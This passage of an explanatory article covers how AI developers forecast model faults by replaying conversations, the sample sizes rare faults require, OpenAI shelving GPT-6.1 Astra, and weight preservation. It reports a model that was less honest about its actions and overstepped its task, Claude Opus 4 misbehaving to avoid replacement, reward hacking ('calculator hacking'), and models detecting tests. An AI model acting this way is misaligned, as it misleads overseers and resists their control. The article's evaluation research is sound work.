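Across three changes of model, 13 rates of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Prompts that had caused earlier failures predicted the direction of 7 of the 13 (54%), which is about chance, while replayed conversations predicted 12 (92%). For extremist content, the old prompts produced no failures in any of the four models, but the rate in ChatGPT rose from 0.8 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

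The Gemma study suggests a reason. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that got harmful content from one generation also worked on another. A new model can therefore resist nearly everything on a list of old attacks and still be easy to break with new ones. The answer key for a test of facts can also go out of date. If the country raised its write-off limit again, a test that still listed 800 euros as the correct answer would fail a model that had learned the new rule.

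Replay also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 sorted conversations into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replay can also be used to look for harmless behaviour. Counting "goblin" in replayed conversations would have been easy, and could have revealed GPT-5.5's habit of using the word even though short, direct questions didn't.

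The forecasts are still rough. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming each fault would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the categories a developer most needs to know about.

### How many answers a test needs

A rare fault can return without appearing in a test at all. Suppose that it affects one answer in 1,000. The chance that n independent answers all avoid it is 0.999ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

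1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 answers. For any rare fault with rate p, the number is roughly 3/p. A test with 500 answers would reveal the one-in-1,000 fault only 39% of the time, yet a product that gave a million answers a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily.

The calculation assumes that the tester recognises the fault whenever it appears. A tester who missed half the cases would need about 6,000 answers. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if the tester asks a few questions many times. Even if both assumptions hold, 3,000 answers without the fault show only that its rate is probably below one in 1,000, so it could still occur.

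OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the same rule, seeing a fault that rare would take about 600,000 answers. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, but they used a stricter standard. They wanted to be confident of seeing a fault at least ten times, which limited the search to faults that occur at least once in about 35,000 answers.

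Some faults are so serious that developers shouldn't wait for them to occur. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million. Developers therefore also need testers who deliberately try to cause the worst failures, even though the results are little help in estimating how often ordinary users would encounter them.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

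A test protects users only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's safety standard. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and less likely to ask before going beyond its task.

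OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and reported that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than four weeks later, the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had got worse in the same area. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so a developer that looked mainly at capability would have seen an improvement.

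The decision meant that OpenAI gave up a release and users missed whatever the model did better. OpenAI said it would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. Bad test results don't always stop a release. Before GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI tested it by replaying employees' coding sessions and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but released it anyway. This may have been reasonable, since some categories are more serious than others. Still, a promise to test each model means little unless the developer also decides how bad a result has to be to stop the release.

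### Notes that outlast a model

Customers can keep their own notes and instructions, although they can't repair a reward. These notes can also help another company's model. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, benefited from notes that Mistral Large had written about banking tasks. An accountant who has saved "equipment write-off limit is 800 euros" can give the same sentence to any new model.

An instruction written to suppress a fault in one model can be carried over unchanged to the next, but it may be unnecessary there or even do harm. Claude Code's word limit, for example, was meant for Opus 4.7 but also made Opus 4.6 slightly worse. When a new model arrives, it makes sense to run some typical tasks with and without each old instruction and delete the instructions that no longer help. Otherwise, the context gradually fills with instructions for faults that no longer exist.

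### Keeping the old weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its public models and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons. Some users prefer a particular model to its successors, and researchers need old models for comparison. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved badly to avoid replacement when it had no other option, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will reduce this risk. The company also allows that models may have interests of their own, so it interviews them before retirement and records their preferences, but it doesn't promise to act on them.

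The programmer Simon Willison supports archiving the weights of retired models, although he rejects the idea that a model has morally relevant preferences about its retirement. Correcting faults is a sufficient practical reason to keep them. If users report a new fault, a developer with the old weights can send the same requests to earlier models and find out when the fault began. But the old weights can't repair the new model by themselves, because nobody knows how to copy a single good behavior from one set of weights to another.

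Preserving a model is much cheaper than keeping it in service. Anthropic says the cost of service rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi explains that the company must keep each old model compatible with its changing systems, and either hold computers ready for it or make users wait while one starts. thezvi adds that Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights would end if the company shut down, and suggests arranging for someone else to take them over.

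Users may therefore lose a model that still exists. Anthropic acknowledges on its *Model deprecations* page that researchers lose access for comparative studies, which would make it hard for outsiders to repeat an experiment like the one by Ford and colleagues. The company has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. It hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

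### Following one fault through later models

A complete record of a correction would include the user's report, the cause, the repair and how often the fault occurred in the next model. No developer appears to have published all four for any single fault. OpenAI's account of the goblins comes closest, but it doesn't include a count for any model trained after the repair.

OpenAI has published a later measurement for another fault, although it doesn't say that users reported it. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. It was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the company found in ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Later testing showed that the replay method would have revealed it before GPT-5.1's release.

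The method did much worse at predicting how common the fault would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product, and have since corrected the difference they think mattered most. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the fault had almost disappeared, when it still affected about one answer in 2,800.
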